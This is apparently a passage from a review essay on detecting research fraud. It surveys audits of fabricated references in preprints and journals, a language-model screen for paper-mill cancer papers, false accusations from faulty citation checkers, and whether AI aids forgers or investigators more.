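Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They looked for cited titles that matched nothing in the main scholarly databases. Some real references also fail to match, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers estimated the total number of fabricated references without judging individual ones. They did this by measuring how far the unmatched share had risen since before language models came into wide use. For example, if the share rose from 1% to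 1.4%, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to fabrication.

By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. If those trends continued through December, the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider this a lower bound because they counted only references whose titles did not exist. Most affected papers had a few fakes among many real references. Ordinary review removed few of them, and 85% of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints were still there when journals published the papers.

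More recent figures suggest that the problem has grown. Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. They found that one in 277 papers from early 2026 had at least one fabricated reference, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). At one computing education conference, fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

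Automatic checkers still make many mistakes on individual references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which were fabricated or had serious errors.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
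| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged sound references about as often as problematic ones. The references came from only three documents, so the ranking could easily change. The errors had ordinary causes, such as badly extracted PDF text and gaps in the databases.

A fabricated reference is good evidence that nobody checked that part of the paper, but the paper's results may still be true. A reference list with no fabrications is weaker evidence of care, because an author can run the tools that detect them and replace whatever is flagged. Zhao and colleagues think it is more common for papers to cite real papers for claims they do not make. These errors are also harder to detect, because a checker has to read and understand both papers.

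### Screening for paper mills

A paper mill is a business that fabricates manuscripts and sells authorship. Many mills reuse templates, changing the gene or the type of cancer but keeping the surrounding sentences. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise such writing from titles and abstracts, using 2,202 retracted cancer papers attributed to mills and an equal number of presumably genuine ones.

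On papers kept out of training, the model caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the genuine ones (12 of 275). On a separate collection of suspect papers compiled by image experts, its recall was again 87% and its false-positive rate was 0.9% (27 of 3,100). When the researchers ran it on 2.65 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, it flagged 261,245 (9.9%).

A flag means the title and abstract resemble those of retracted paper-mill articles. The number of flagged papers that came from mills depends on the false-positive rate. With 9.9% of papers flagged, if the rate is 4.4%, mills produced about 6.7% of the literature and about 108,000 flags are false. If the rate is 0.9%, mills produced about 10.4% and about 21,000 flags are false. Scancar and colleagues estimate that roughly 30% of flags would be false if mills had produced a tenth of the papers.

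Even the higher false-positive rate may underestimate how often ordinary papers would be wrongly flagged. Nobody can certify thousands of papers as genuine, so the researchers took their controls from four elite journals, from Nordic institutions and, for training, from highly cited Taiwanese work. A sound but formulaic paper in a minor journal may look more like a paper-mill product than any of these controls do.

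This matters most for authors in China, where the model flagged 36% of cancer papers, compared with 2% in the United States. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have partly learned a national writing style. They take some reassurance from the mill papers it missed, 90% of which had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all the validation papers. But about half of the validation papers were controls, few of them from China, so roughly 90% of the mill papers must have had Chinese first authors. We would therefore expect about the same share among the missed papers whether or not the model is biased. A better test would use many ordinary Chinese papers that experts had checked in detail.

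Other evidence does support the model. It flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers in which earlier researchers had found suspect cell lines or genetic sequences, although it was never given those details. Three journals now use it to choose manuscripts for closer inspection, and people make the final decisions. The journals do not tell authors when a manuscript is flagged, because mills could use that information to change their templates.

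### False accusations

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research pointed to works that did not exist. A reader's question prompted him to recheck the result, and he withdrew the claim that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). His program had read the references from PDFs, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the text that followed. When he took the references from the authors' source files instead, he found that 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated.

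Of the 939 citations the program had originally listed as phantoms, he could match 731 to entries in the source files, and none of those was fabricated. The program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, so it missed the nine fabrications they contained, out of 13 in total.

Nine of the 13 fakes combined parts of real publications. One cited the well-known paper Self-Refine with its correct arXiv identifier but with invented authors and extra words in the title. A tool that only looked up the identifier would have confirmed the reference. An automatic comparison of author names caught two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

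An accused researcher can lose a publication or a job, and the penalties are becoming more automatic. ACL, the language-processing conference, issued a statement in 2026 on rejecting papers with fabricated references, and arXiv plans to ban authors who submit them, according to sources cited by Badalova and Mayr. Human checking before any penalty is therefore essential. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 candidate references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated after conservative checks by hand.

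Even a correct finding may not show who is to blame. An impossible mean may be a typing error, and a researcher who used a fake Kaggle dataset may have thought it was real. The 2026 commentary on GRIM recommends stating the assumptions with the result, for example that a mean is impossible if every answer was a whole number and the sample size is right. An author can respond to that by producing the questionnaire. A website's 85% rating of a blot is much harder to answer because it comes without a reason.

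### Whether AI helps forgers or investigators more

Investigators can now check references, arithmetic and images in bulk. Schneider (2026), in *How AI will end science fraud*, writes that AI can find tiny duplicated sections in chemical spectra, which used to expose forgers who assembled fake spectra from pieces of real ones. But he adds that AI can generate a convincing spectrum, and even the raw data behind it, without duplicating anything. He leaves open whether detection or forgery will prevail.

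*I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026) reports a more hopeful case. Its author got Claude Opus 4.6 to write a polished but nonsensical paper on protein folding, then gave it to a fresh session of the same model, which recommended a "strong reject" and identified the false premise, the invalid theorem and a link to code that did not exist. However, the test used only one deliberately absurd paper, and the author did not revise it after the rejection. AI reviewers have accepted many fabricated papers with less outlandish claims.

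Forgers can run any public test before they submit, as Taloni and colleagues did in the role of a forger. This gives them an advantage over investigators, who have to guess what forgers will change. A screen that recognises templates will also miss more papers from paper mills if the mills have AI write every abstract from scratch, since no text detector can separate two kinds of text that barely differ.

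A published paper stays available, so investigators can recheck it with newer tools. A forger who evaded the tools of 2024 also has to evade those of 2030, and cannot alter the paper in the meantime. Gosselin raises the possibility that current detectors work better on fakes from older, cruder generators. Later detection deters forgers only if someone acts on the results, and Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

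Better checking tools should make fake references harder to publish, because journals can look references up in databases that the forger does not control. Fake blots and patient tables will probably be harder to catch, because outsiders cannot see the laboratory or clinic they supposedly came from. As generated versions improve, the published blot or table will be weaker evidence on its own, and journals will have to ask for original image files, instrument records or hospital confirmation.

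### Fakes that nobody has counted

All these figures include only cases that someone detected or could estimate, and they depend heavily on the method used. The *Lancet* audit identified 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of biomedical papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The two audits covered somewhat different collections and also counted differently. The *Lancet* team confirmed fakes individually but could verify only references with a standard identifier, so it missed fakes without one. Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from the rise in unmatched titles, so their estimate could include some real but poorly indexed papers.

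Neither audit could measure its recall, because neither had a complete list of fakes. Zhao and colleagues also accepted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it. This avoids flagging obscure real works as fake, but it could also let through a fabricated reference that other authors have copied. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations in other papers, so the databases that checkers rely on are becoming less reliable.

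Comparing two checkers can give a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one finds 60 fakes in a collection, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second caught half of the first's fakes, so if the two work independently it probably caught half of all fakes, which puts the total at 100. But if the collection contains another 100 fakes that neither can detect, the two lists are the same and the estimate is still 100.

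Trends are just as hard to interpret. The number of cancer papers flagged each year as resembling mill products peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have acted against mills, that databases may not yet list all the recent papers, or that mills may have used AI to move to new templates. In the last case, fakes could have increased while flags fell. There is no trend to interpret for AI-made blots, since Gosselin was unsure whether any had entered the biological literature.
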